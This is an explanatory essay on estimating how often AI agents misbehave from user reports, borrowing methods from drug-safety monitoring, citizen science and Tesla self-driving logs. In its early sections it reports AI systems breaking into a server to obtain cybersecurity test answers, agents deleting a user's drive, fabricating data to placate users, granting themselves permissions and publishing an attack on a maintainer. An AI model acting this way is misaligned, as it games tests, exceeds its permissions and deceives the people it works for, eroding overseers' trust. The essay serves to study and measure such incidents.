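Nobody outside the companies knows the number of sessions, and probably nobody knows how willing users are to post. It seems quite possible that agent use doubled in four months, given the new products. A 2.45-fold rise in willingness to post is a bigger assumption, but users could also have become better at noticing problems, and several small increases can multiply into a large one.

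Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme. They say that wider use and changes in reporting could have caused the rise in their counts. But they suggest that the counts can still indicate whether scheming is becoming more or less common. The counts can do so only if the share of events that gets reported stays steady, or if someone measures how it changes.

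| Possible cause of a rise | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| More use of agents | Monthly sessions for each product, counting only those in which the AI can act on files or accounts |
| More willingness to post | A monthly survey asking the same kinds of user whether an agent disobeyed them and whether they posted about it |
| Better noticing | Expert review of randomly chosen sessions, compared with what their users noticed |
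| Old stories retold | The date of each event, as well as the date of the post |
| Errors in scoring | Human review of a random sample of flagged and rejected posts from every month |
| A change in the models | Failures per session from operators' logs, or repeated tests of each version on the same tasks |

Outsiders could collect much of this themselves. The survey looks especially worthwhile because it would also reach people who had a problem but never posted about it.

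### A fall in spring and a surge in July

The Observatory's later figures rose and fell sharply. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 158 incidents in June, 306 in July, and a total of 1,664 by 9 August. The 30 days to 7 August had 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day, exceeding the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports a record set by a small margin. If the March peak also covers 30 days, the comparison is between about 315 incidents and 338, and chance could easily produce that difference.

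Incidents fell from their March peak to 158 in June, or 5.3 a day, about half the peak rate. People are unlikely to have halved their use of agents that spring. Models might have become better behaved and then worse again, or the Observatory might have changed its search. Users may also have lost interest in posting about agents that ignored them, until something revived that interest.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport traces the recent run of stories about AI systems going rogue to July, when an OpenAI system broke into a company's server to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Reports of break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems followed. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* starts its account of the affair on 16 July.

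The published totals give a rough idea of when the rise happened. There were 306 incidents in July and 338 from 9 July to 7 August. Both periods include 9 to 31 July, so the first seven days of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. The daily rate was therefore clearly higher after the news than at the start of July.

A rise in user reports could reflect publicity or the release of a badly behaved model. Daily report counts for each product could help separate the two. Publicity about AI agents in general should raise reports about many companies' products within days, while a bad release should mostly raise reports about one product.

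### Faked and misread screenshots

Anyone can edit a screenshot or invent the story that goes with it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this and try to limit the effect of fakes by instructing Claude to penalise jokes, memes, promotions and scams, where fakes are more likely, and to judge whether the evidence is plausible. If Claude is unsure between two scores, it must choose the lower one.

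A plausibility test should remove careless fakes, but a careful fake will pass because it looks like a plausible incident. The researchers admit that some reports may be inauthentic and suggest contacting the people who posted them when more certainty is needed.

Links to shared chats are better evidence than screenshots because they lead to a copy on the AI company's own site, which users can't alter. But the links mostly come from chatbots, while the dramatic cases tend to involve agents running on someone's own machine. The pipeline already records what kind of evidence each post contains, so the Observatory could publish separate trends for links and screenshots. A rise in screenshots alone would be a reason for suspicion.

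Misinterpreted incidents are probably a bigger problem than forged ones. In one case that looks genuine, Google's coding agent Antigravity was told to clear a cache and deleted everything on the user's D: drive. The agent may have disobeyed, or it may have got the folder wrong. Claude is instructed to assume an ordinary error when unsure, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the most harmful incidents in their collection are hard to verify as scheming.

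Many of the posts also rely on what the AI said about itself. One agent "admitted" to making up trading results to sound authoritative, and another to inventing data so that its user would stop being angry. A chatbot will often agree with a user who accuses it of something, so these confessions are weak evidence of motive. The made-up data is much better evidence, if someone can verify that it was made up.

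The highest-scoring incident had evidence from more than one person. An AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. The maintainer wrote a public account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly ask for such a post. Probably few of the other 697 incidents were checked this thoroughly.

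In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. They argue that researcher bias, loose methods and the lack of an agreed standard of evidence undermined the ape research, and that much scheming research isn't rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. The Observatory's cases come from ordinary use, which answers a different criticism, that experiments on scheming are artificial. But its cases are still selected for being striking, by thousands of users instead of a researcher.

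### What news-based databases miss

Older incident databases start from news reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit cases to, links its entries to press coverage. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database gained 148 entries from May through July 2026. The Observatory recorded more than twice as many incidents in July alone.

The AI Incident Database and the Observatory overlap less than their names suggest. A recent entry in the database concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reading system to track a woman. The Observatory would exclude it because no AI disobeyed anyone. Few newspapers, meanwhile, would report that a coding agent gave itself extra permissions on somebody's project. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents,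 and they blame journalists' preference for stories with novelty, emotion or a measurable harm such as a death.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that uses AI to sort news articles. It holds about 18,700 incidents and hazards. The monitor labelled job losses at Barclays an AI incident after the bank said that greater use of AI had helped it cut its workforce by 5%. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers the Observatory's July figures, so more than 300 incidents became a single record. Counting records would give those incidents the same weight as the cuts at one bank.

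Whether news coverage of AI incidents is rising also depends on the denominator. The OECD notes that these incidents have been getting more media attention but make up a shrinking share of all AI news. Editors' interest affects both trends, so neither is strong evidence of how often AI systems fail.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. More consistent labels would make the existing entries easier to compare, but they can't add incidents that no journalist wrote about.

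User reports may miss many incidents. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Some of those probably happened in internal training or testing, which users of X could not have seen, so dividing the total by the Observatory's 1,664 would not reliably show how much user reports miss.

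### What drug regulators know about missing reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients in Britain can report suspected side effects of medicines. The regulator can't vouch for every report, but analysing them together is still useful. The comparison is a good one, and drug-safety researchers have also measured how much such schemes miss.

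Researchers estimate under-reporting of drug reactions by monitoring patients in hospitals or general practices, counting the reactions, and checking how many were reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir that put under-reporting at around 94%. If only 6% of reactions are reported, there are about 17 reactions for every report.

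Even severe events can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, yet only 4% of 674 episodes in Canada over six years were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. An observer who used the Australian rate to correct the Canadian count would underestimate the number of episodes by a factor of about 18.

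Low reporting also makes trends harder to trust, because the smaller the share of events people report, the more the count can grow without any change in how often those events happen. If the share of reactions reported rises from 6% to 12%, the number of reports doubles. At the Australian centre, even perfect reporting could have raised the count by only 40%. The share of AI agents' misbehaviour that ends up on X is unknown but surely small.

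The number of reports can rise sharply as a reporting system becomes established. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, note that reports in Ghana rose from 13 per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018. Better reporting probably explains most of this increase, because the country's medicines are very unlikely to have become ten times as dangerous in six years. Increased use of medicines may also have contributed.

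Practical obstacles can keep people from reporting problems. In *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region*, about two thirds of 210 pharmacists blamed under-reporting on a lack of forms, and 43% blamed heavy workloads. About a quarter each mentioned doubt about what had caused the reaction and fear of legal consequences. A programmer needs no form to post on X, but may well have similar doubts about whether the agent or their own instructions caused a deletion.

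Publicity, which the FDA lists among the influences on reporting, can quickly make people less reluctant to report. Patients learn from a news story which symptom to look for and which drug to blame, so both true and mistaken reports can increase.

### Comparing complaints with complaints

Regulators keep collecting these reports because they can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that clinical trials miss, as *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* explains. The proportional reporting ratio can be used to look for signs of such reactions without knowing how many people take a drug. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the same share for other drugs.

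The calculation works in the same way for AI systems. Suppose observers collect 200 complaints about system A, of which 40 concern deleted files, and 600 complaints about other systems, of which 30 do. The ratio is

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{40/200}{30/600}=\frac{20\%}{5\%}=4$$

Complaints about A are four times as likely to involve deletion as complaints about the others. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 2.6 to 6.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

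Unlike a raw count of deletion complaints, the ratio doesn't depend on how many users A has or how willing they are to complain in general. If either doubled, observers would expect 80 deletion complaints out of 400, but the share would still be 20% and the ratio would still be 4.

But a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that A deletes files four times as often. The table adds invented session counts to the same complaints.

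| | System A | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 7.5 million |
| Deletion complaints | 40 | 30 |
| Deletion complaints per million sessions | 4 | 4 |
| All complaints per million sessions | 20 | 80 |

In this example, users of A complain about deletions exactly as often as everyone else, but the ratio is high because they complain much less about other things. If A's developer fixed half of A's other faults, complaints about those faults would fall from 160 to 80. Deletions would then make up 40 of the remaining 120 complaints, and the ratio would rise to 6.7 even though A had only improved.

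Publicity about one fault of one product can have the same effect. If a widely shared story about A led twice as many of its users to post about deletions, there would be 80 deletion complaints out of 240, and the ratio would again be 6.7. The products compared also have to be similar, because a coding agent will always look bad next to chatbots that have no access to files.

The Observatory's comparison with screened posts uses the same kind of ratio, but compares two periods instead of two products. Incidents made up 0.21% of the screened posts in the first month and 0.60% in the last, a ratio of 2.9. The ratio accounts for overall growth in posting, but it would rise if there were fewer jokes and vague complaints, as well as if there were more real incidents.

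An observer who finds a high ratio should first read the complaints to see whether they describe separate events and whether most of them followed a news story. If the ratio still looks high after allowing for duplicates and news coverage, the observer should give system A and similar products the same cleanup jobs in disposable folders and count what each one deletes.

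## How to check volunteers' reports: lessons from citizen science

The Observatory checked its scoring on 52 posts. Volunteer wildlife projects have run much larger checks, partly because many scientists doubted that amateurs' records were good enough to use. Research in which members of the public collect or classify the data is called citizen science, and some of its methods would work with little change on reports about AI systems.

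### Asking several people about the same picture

Snapshot Serengeti put photographs from automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park online and asked the public to name the animals. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016), in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, report that more than 28,000 untrained volunteers classified 1.51 million pictures. About 27 people classified each picture, and the most common answer was accepted. Experts checked a random sample of 3,829 pictures and agreed with the accepted answer on 97.9% of them. Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time. Individual experts matched the experts' agreed answer 96.6% of the time, slightly less often than the crowd did.

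Voting helps because a majority is wrong only when several people make a mistake on the same item. If $n$ judges (an odd number) are each right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}a^k(1-a)^{n-k}$$

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, all three are right with probability $0.8^3=0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.384$. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

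Five people who are each right 85% of the time should together be right at least 97% of the time if their errors were independent, but groups of five Serengeti volunteers reached only about 90%. The likely reason is that some pictures, such as those of blurred or half-hidden animals, are hard for everybody, so volunteers tend to get the same ones wrong. For very rare animals such as civets and striped hyenas, accuracy stayed low even with 30 volunteers.

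A shared rumour does more damage than a blurred picture. If five judges all repeat what they read in one post, their majority is right only as often as the post is. If the rumour is false and half of the judges believe it, while the rest are still right 80% of the time, each judge has a 40% chance of being right. A majority of five is then right only 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Developers who took Hunter Alpha for DeepSeek V4 had all seen the same rumoured specifications, so their number added little to the evidence.

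An observer of AI systems could give each transcript to three or five readers who can't see one another's answers. Comparing their answers would catch careless reading. Agreement among forum users that a model has got worse doesn't provide the same check, because they have read one another's posts.

Experts' time is best spent on the pictures that volunteers disagree about most. Swanson and colleagues scored how evenly the votes on each picture were spread, from 0 if everyone agreed to 1 if every answer chosen had equal support. The answer with the most votes was right 99.8% of the time when the score was below 0.5, but 71% of the time when it was above 0.75.

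The volunteers' overall accuracy of 97.9% mostly reflects common animals. They were right every time they labelled a picture as a giraffe, but only half the time when they labelled one as an aardwolf, which is a rare animal. Unwanted deletions are also rare in AI transcripts, so readers could be right about 98% of all transcripts and still be wrong about half of the deletions they report.

### Keeping the evidence for a second look

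On iNaturalist, people post photographs and sound recordings of wild plants and animals, and other users identify them. A record becomes "research grade" when it has a photo or recording, a date and a location, and more than two thirds of the identifiers agree on the species. The photo stays online, so a specialist can check the identification years later.

In the largest such check, iNaturalist (2024) sent 10,000 random observations to experienced users, and more than 2,750 of them took part. Research-grade records were 95% accurate, but those of common European fungi were only 81% accurate, with a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points. The 95% is partly a measure of agreement among users. By iNaturalist's account, the organisers assumed that the checkers were right and let them see the existing identifications. To qualify as a checker for a group of species, a user needed only three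 earlier identifications that had improved a record's identification and won other users' support.

Outside specialists have found similar accuracy for some groups. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes how 50 experts checked plant records from three national parks and found that research-grade records were 97% accurate.

A photograph often isn't enough to check a volunteer's identification of a moss. In *Citizen science data as a tool for monitoring moss diversity in Poland*, Latoszewski, Świsłowski and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,654 randomly chosen research-grade records. The photo matched the name in 70.4% of them and clearly contradicted it in three (0.2%). The other 29.4% could not be settled, because telling many mosses apart takes a microscope. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 30%. Some of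 the unsettled names may rest on good evidence that was never uploaded, since twelve people supplied 65.5% of all the records and half of those twelve said they regularly used a microscope or hand lens.

Accuracy can vary widely even within one group of animals. Sherbourne, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Community Science*, checked research-grade records of small mammals in Ontario. They found almost no errors for the star-nosed mole, which has a distinctive appearance, but 19.9% of the northern flying squirrel records were wrong and another 22.8% were unidentifiable.

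A transcript of an AI session can show that the agent ran a command to delete a folder, but it usually doesn't show which version of the model ran it. Working out the version from the transcript is like identifying a moss, rather than a giraffe, from a photograph. The classifiers described earlier had trouble telling closely related models apart. An expert can usually identify a specimen's species, with a microscope if necessary, but nobody outside the company can re-examine a closed model after its owner has withdrawn it. Users therefore need to record the version at the time of the session.

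Observers could also grade their evidence instead of just accepting or rejecting it. *A Method for Conveying Confidence in iNaturalist Observations* sorts records of non-native sea life into low, medium and high confidence. The score depends on how distinctive the species is, how clearly the image shows the necessary features, and how precise the location is. A score for AI reports could depend on how distinctive the failure is, how complete the transcript is, and how well the user documented the system's version.

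### Filters, planted records and known answers

eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology runs, takes lists of birds from birdwatchers around the world, mostly without photographs. It relies on filters and local experts. Volunteers who know a region set the highest count they would expect for each species on each date. In Lubbock County, Texas, for example, the filter flags any report of more than ten Chihuahuan ravens. A flagged sighting stays out of public view until a volunteer reviewer accepts it, and the reviewer may ask for a description, photo or recording. The rarer the bird, the more evidence the reviewer wants.

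Streby and three anonymous colleagues (2026), in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, tested eBird in 2017 by creating 196 fictitious birdwatchers and submitting lists of birds that nobody had seen. eBird accepted all 19,295 sightings that fitted expectations and 27 of 93 sightings slightly outside the expected season or range.

Streby and colleagues conclude that eBird's data almost entirely reflect eBird's own expectations. In a comment posted with the study, Alexander Lin-Moore replies that the system caught most of the fakes that triggered its filters, as it is meant to. Lin-Moore is right about the unusual sightings. The researchers treat the 71% of these that eBird didn't accept as a sign of how it handles true but unexpected sightings, but all of them were false and came with stock notes instead of real evidence. The study's result for ordinary sightings is stronger.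 It shows that the filter doesn't test whether a plausible report is true, but it doesn't show how many real birdwatchers submit false reports.

The Observatory's plausibility test has the same weakness, and such a filter can also distort a trend. When eBird updates a filter, it rechecks old records against it and may hide sightings that were previously public. Someone tracking AI failures who revised the definition of a credible failure would need to rescore every month's reports by the new rule, which requires keeping the rejected reports.

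Observers can plant test items more easily in AI tracking than in birdwatching. They can run an agent in a disposable folder and compare the files before and after to learn whether it deleted something it had been told to keep. Mixing transcripts of these runs with real ones would show how often each reader misses a deletion and how often they report one that didn't happen. It is fairer to tell volunteers that some transcripts are tests, without saying which, than to let them spend time on tests unknowingly.

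A short test gives only a rough estimate of one reader's accuracy. Someone who gets 16 out of 20 items right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The test items also need to resemble the real ones, or readers will score well on obvious deletions in the test and then do badly on the doubtful cases that make up the real count.

### Giving better judges more weight

Once an observer knows each reader's error rates, a simple majority wastes information. Bayes' rule gives better readers more say. Let $p$ be the base rate, and let $\text{se}_j$ and $\text{sp}_j$ be reader $j$'s sensitivity and specificity. If the readers' errors are independent, the odds that a reported event is real are

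$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\prod_{j\text{ says yes}}\frac{\text{se}_j}{1-\text{sp}_j}\times\prod_{j\text{ says no}}\frac{1-\text{se}_j}{\text{sp}_j}$$

Suppose half of the reports are real. Five readers who are right 60% of the time say that a deletion happened, and one who is right 90% of the time says that it didn't. Each of the five multiplies the odds of a deletion by 1.5, for a combined factor of 7.6, and the better reader divides them by 9. The chance that the deletion happened is then 46%, so the one good reader narrowly outweighs the five poor ones.

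The Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates these error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. In outline, it starts with the majority's answer to each item, measures how often each judge disagrees with it, and gives the more reliable judges more weight. The new weights change some of the answers, so the model measures the judges again and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

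The method depends on judges making their mistakes independently. If most of them believe the same false rumour, the model will treat it as the correct answer and rate the judges who disagreed as less accurate. Including items with known answers protects against this because those answers don't depend on what most judges believe.

Weights should also depend on the question. iNaturalist's *Identification quality experiment update* found a strong link between people's past record on a group of species and whether their identifications in that group were right. A programmer who reads command logs well may be bad at recognising a model from its prose, so an AI project would need separate scores for the two tasks.

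### Recording what was looked for and not found

Better judging makes a count of failures more accurate, but it doesn't turn the count into a rate. eBird's most useful idea for AI tracking is the complete checklist, explained in its guide for researchers. A birdwatcher records an outing, then states whether the list includes every species they could detect and identify. If it does, each species missing from the list counts as looked for and not found. If a thrush is missing from an incomplete list, there may have been no thrush, or the birdwatcher may have noticed one and not recorded it.

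Birdwatchers also record on each list when the outing started, how long it lasted, how far the party walked and how many people were looking. Suppose birdwatchers in one county report wood thrushes on 40 checklists one June and 80 the next. If they submitted 400 complete checklists the first June and 1,000 the second, the share with a thrush fell from 10% to 8%, even though the number with one doubled. If the second year's outings were also much shorter, the share may have fallen without any decline in thrushes.

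The denominator of a rate has to match the question. The guide's example data for the US state of Georgia contain 41,432 reports of wood thrushes and about 1.12 million checklists. Dividing reports by checklists gives 3.7%, but that figure mixes complete lists with incomplete ones, and summer outings with winter ones, when the thrushes have migrated. Someone observing an AI system should likewise divide file deletions only by sessions in which the AI could delete files.

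*Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data* (Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues, 2021), from the lab that runs eBird, measured how much it helps to record observers' effort. The researchers mapped where birds live using several versions of the same data, some with key information removed, then tested the maps against checklists from another year and a standardised survey. The maps improved most when the researchers used complete checklists and accounted for differences in effort. How much they improved varied with the species and the amount of data.

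Relative frequencies can also agree across very different projects. UC Davis' *Can Citizen Science be Trusted?* reports that iNaturalist and eBird showed similar seasonal patterns for over 97% of 254 bird species. Two groups of AI users who recorded their sessions separately could compare their results in the same way, though this would miss any error both groups shared.

To produce a complete checklist for AI, a volunteer would agree in advance to log every session in which an agent can change files. Software could do most of the logging, so recording an uneventful session would take almost no effort. The volunteer would still have to report whether anything unwanted happened and whether the log missed any sessions.

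Such a panel would be poor at finding rare failures. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, two deletions per 100,000 sessions, a hundred volunteers logging 50 sessions a month each would expect to see one deletion in ten months. They would learn much more about common problems, such as an agent ignoring an instruction. Volunteers are also likely to differ from other users, so their rate would have to be adjusted for the work they give the agent before it could apply to other people.

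### Estimating what everyone missed

Even a complete checklist doesn't prove that a bird was absent. Royle and Kéry (2007) cite estimates that bird surveys detect about 76% of the species present in a year in North America and 89% in Switzerland. Ecologists visit each site several times to estimate what they missed.

Let $\psi$ be the share of sites where the species lives, and $d$ the chance that one visit finds it if it is there. Over $T$ visits, the chance that a site yields no sighting at all is

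$$\psi(1-d)^T+(1-\psi)$$

The first part covers sites where every visit missed the species, and the second covers sites where it doesn't live. These two kinds of site look the same in the data. But we can estimate $d$ from sites where somebody found the species, by looking at the visits there that missed it. If $d$ is 50%, three visits all miss the species at one occupied site in eight. Finding it at 35 sites out of 100 would then suggest that it lives at 40. The study of damaged street trees used repeat reports in a similar way.

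This reasoning assumes that nobody reports the species where it is absent. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, show how quickly it breaks down. If each visit to an empty site has a chance $f$ of a false report, the chance of at least one over $T$ visits is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

With a false-report rate of only 5% per visit, five visits will produce at least one false sighting at 23% of empty sites. In simulations where the species lived at 60% of sites, the standard model estimated 69–72% at that error rate and 76–82% at a 10% error rate. Extra visits, which normally improve an estimate, here add chances for a mistake and push the apparent share of occupied sites towards 100%.

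Royle and Link also applied a model that allows for false reports to a survey with 50 stops and 11 visits to each. Their estimate of the share of stops with song sparrows fell from 52% to 41%. They estimated the false-report rate at 1.9% per visit, which is enough to explain the gap, since 11 visits would produce at least one false report at about 19% of the empty stops.

The lower figure may be wrong. The researchers couldn't tell from the data alone which group of sites was occupied, so they had to assume that people report a species more often where it lives than where it doesn't. The model can also misclassify sites where a bird is hard to find as empty sites with occasional false reports.

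Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, addressed this by separating certain reports from uncertain ones. They tested the method on data from an experiment in which observers listened to recorded frog calls, so the right answers were known. The standard model overestimated how many sites had the frog by nearly 80%. When the researchers marked a small portion of the true detections as certain, their models were highly accurate. In simulations, keeping the uncertain reports also produced better estimates than discarding them.

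They then applied the method to wild frogs in Maryland. They counted a record as certain if a frog was seen or handled or a loud chorus was heard, and as uncertain if there were only a few scattered calls. The estimate for the pickerel frog fell by more than half. But the data only barely favoured the model that allowed for false reports for that species, so the size of the correction is doubtful.

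The same problem arises when people search AI transcripts. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 1,000 transcripts. One finds 30 unwanted deletions, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%, so the 20 are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 50. But if six entries on each list are mistakes and the 12 shared entries are correct, the reviewers really found 24 and 14 deletions. The estimate should then be 28, so the mistakes nearly doubled it. The observer should therefore get conclusive evidence for a sample of the entries, such as a command log together with a record of the files before and after.

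Repeat-visit models also assume that a site stays the same between visits. This is usually reasonable for frogs over one spring. But an AI company can replace an AI model in the middle of a study without changing its name, so runs of the same task on Monday and Friday may test two different models. Reviewers who reread a saved transcript don't have this problem, because the recorded session can't change.

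An observer can identify an animal correctly but record it at the wrong site. *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* estimated an average false-detection rate of 4.3% for calls in a survey of pikas, small mammals related to rabbits. In those cases, the surveyors had probably recognised the call correctly but heard a pika outside the survey area. A user who reports a real deletion but names the wrong version of Claude makes the same kind of error, and an expert who reviewed only the deletion would not catch it.

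### A minimum record for an AI session

A useful report about an AI system would borrow iNaturalist's evidence and eBird's record of effort. At a minimum, it would contain:

- **Version:** the exact model identifier that the service reported, any switch to another model during the session, and the version of the agent software. If the service shows only a product name, the record should give that name and mark the version as unknown.
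- **Time:** the start and end of the session, with the time zone, so that others can match it to releases and outages.
- **Settings:** the system prompt if the user can see it, the reasoning and randomness settings, and what the agent had permission to read, change or delete.
- **Task:** what the user asked for, in the original words, and what the agent had to work on.
- **Full transcript:** every message, command, result and error in the session, including what came before the failure. The user should keep the original file, even if confidential code means that only a trusted reviewer can see it.
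- **Uneventful uses:** an entry for every session of the same kind in the period, including those in which nothing went wrong, and a statement of whether the log is complete.

For an uneventful session, volunteers would usually need to record only the version, times, settings, kind of task and outcome. They should also save the full transcripts of a few of these sessions, chosen at random, because the user may have missed a failure.

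## Estimating a failure rate from volunteers' logs: Tesla's driving software

Some Tesla owners log their drives with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. They post the logs to a public website, the FSD Community Tracker. Because the logs cover uneventful drives as well as failures, they provide the denominator needed to estimate a failure rate.

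### What the volunteers log

Elias Martinez, one of the first people to test FSD, runs the tracker. *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025) describes how drivers record problems on the car's screen as they happen. The tracker's top contributors receive weekly recognition.

A disengagement happens when the driver takes over from the software. The FSD Community Tracker classes a disengagement as critical if it concerned safety, such as when the driver takes over to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane is non-critical. Lightly tapping the accelerator to speed the car up doesn't count as a disengagement.

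The tracker's main figure is miles per critical disengagement. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* reported 342 miles for version 13.2.9, based on about 40,000 logged miles. Tesla published no such figure at the time, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, had twice shared the tracker's data approvingly.

The figure depends heavily on where people drive, because highways are easier than city streets. An apparently dramatic improvement shrank when Martinez counted only city driving, where the figure rose from 21 to 40 miles (Fortune, 2025). The older version's highway results also included builds from before Tesla replaced its highway software.

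### The rise and fall of version 14

In late 2025, FSD seemed to improve twentyfold with version 14.1 and then lose most of the gain with version 14.2. Dominik Roth extracted the tracker's data and published an analysis of the apparent drop. This table gives the values plotted in Roth's charts.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | City only | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
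|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

Roth's text describes the peak as 9,300 city miles, but the code for the charts labels that figure (9,263 before rounding) as all roads and lists 4,109 for the city. Because of this mistake, a reader who compared 9,263 with version 14.2's city figure would find a thirteenfold fall, when the real fall was about sixfold.

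Roth considered three explanations for the decline. Version 14.1 went only to early-access testers, while 14.2 came with a free trial for about 1.5 million cars, so inexperienced users might have taken over more often. The software might have got worse. Or the peak might have been based on so few events that it was bound to fall as people drove more miles. Roth concluded that the third explanation was mostly right, and that one later build, 14.3.2, had been worse.

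The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, more than fivefold. The miles figure fell by about the same factor, so the two measures agree. Part of the argument is that the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moved", from 99.8% to 98.9%, but that change looks small only when the chart shows the drives that went well.

### What a handful of events can show

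If critical disengagements happen independently at a constant rate $r$ per mile, the probability of exactly $k$ of them in $m$ miles is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-rm}(rm)^k}{k!}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that testers drove 9,300 miles and had one critical disengagement. To find the 95% confidence interval, write $x$ for the expected number of events, $rm$. The upper limit is the value of $x$ at which seeing one event or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

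$$e^{-x}(1+x)=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx 5.57$$

The lower limit is the value at which seeing even one event would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$1-e^{-x}=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx 0.025$$

Dividing 9,300 miles by each limit gives a range from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles per event. The range narrows only as events accumulate. The next table shows this for the same average of 9,300 miles per event.

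| Events | Miles driven | 95% interval, miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,300 | 1,700–370,000 |
| 5 | 46,500 | 4,000–29,000 |
| 20 | 186,000 | 6,000–15,000 |
| 100 | 930,000 | 7,600–11,400 |

The tracker gives more precise estimates for less reliable software, because failures accumulate faster. Version 13.2.9 averaged 342 miles per event over 40,000 miles, which implies about 117 events. Electrek reports that the other 13.2 builds averaged just over 500 miles per event over a little more than 50,000 miles, which implies about 100 events. The event rate on 13.2.9 was therefore about 1.5 times as high, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.9. The difference in the logs is probably real, but they don't show whether the software, the drivers or the roads caused it.

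If events occur at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $m$ miles is $e^{-rm}$, which falls to 5% when $rm$ is about 3. So when testers see no events, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about $3/m$, a result known as the rule of three.

Roth's state forecasts do not account for this. Testers in Tennessee had logged no critical disengagement, and Roth treats the 5,021 miles he lists for the state as a lower bound on the miles per event. If 5,021 miles is the distance they drove, the 95% lower bound is only about 1,700 miles, no better than the 1,950 Roth gives for the whole fleet.

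The rule also shows that volunteers are far from being able to certify a driverless car. According to Electrek, Tesla's head of FSD, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that unsupervised driving would need about 700,000 miles per critical intervention. To show that rate with 95% confidence, testers would have to drive 2.1 million miles without a critical intervention.

### Was the peak just luck?

Roth doesn't report how many critical disengagements the version 14.1 figure is based on, and instead cites a "wide" confidence interval as proof that the data were limited. But the interval on the chart runs from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, which is narrower relative to its estimate than any other version's. Estimating the rate that precisely would take about 20,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles. Volunteers had logged only hundreds of thousands of miles by 2025, so the interval doesn't measure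 the uncertainty in the rate.

If 14.1 was really no better than 14.2, we would expect 5.6 critical disengagements in 9,263 miles. Luck would produce one or none about 2.4% of the time. If the peak instead came from two events in twice as many miles, luck would produce a result that good only about one time in 1,000.

So luck alone is a plausible explanation only if the figure rests on a single event. Even then, the run would have to be unusual. But among dozens of builds, a few will look extreme by chance, and people noticed version 14.1 because its figure was extreme. More likely, the testers, their routes or the software also differed between the two versions.

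### Comparing experienced testers, then the same testers

To check for the effect of new users, Roth used the tracker's option to exclude people with less than 50 miles. This changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point on any version, so Roth rejected new users as the explanation.

The share with a critical disengagement rose from 0.6% on version 14.1 to 1.1% on 14.2, a large increase for such a small share. Leaving out light users lowers the 14.1 figure to 0.2% but keeps the 14.2 figure at 1.1%, which makes the decline in performance steeper. This is good evidence that people who barely tried the software didn't cause the decline.

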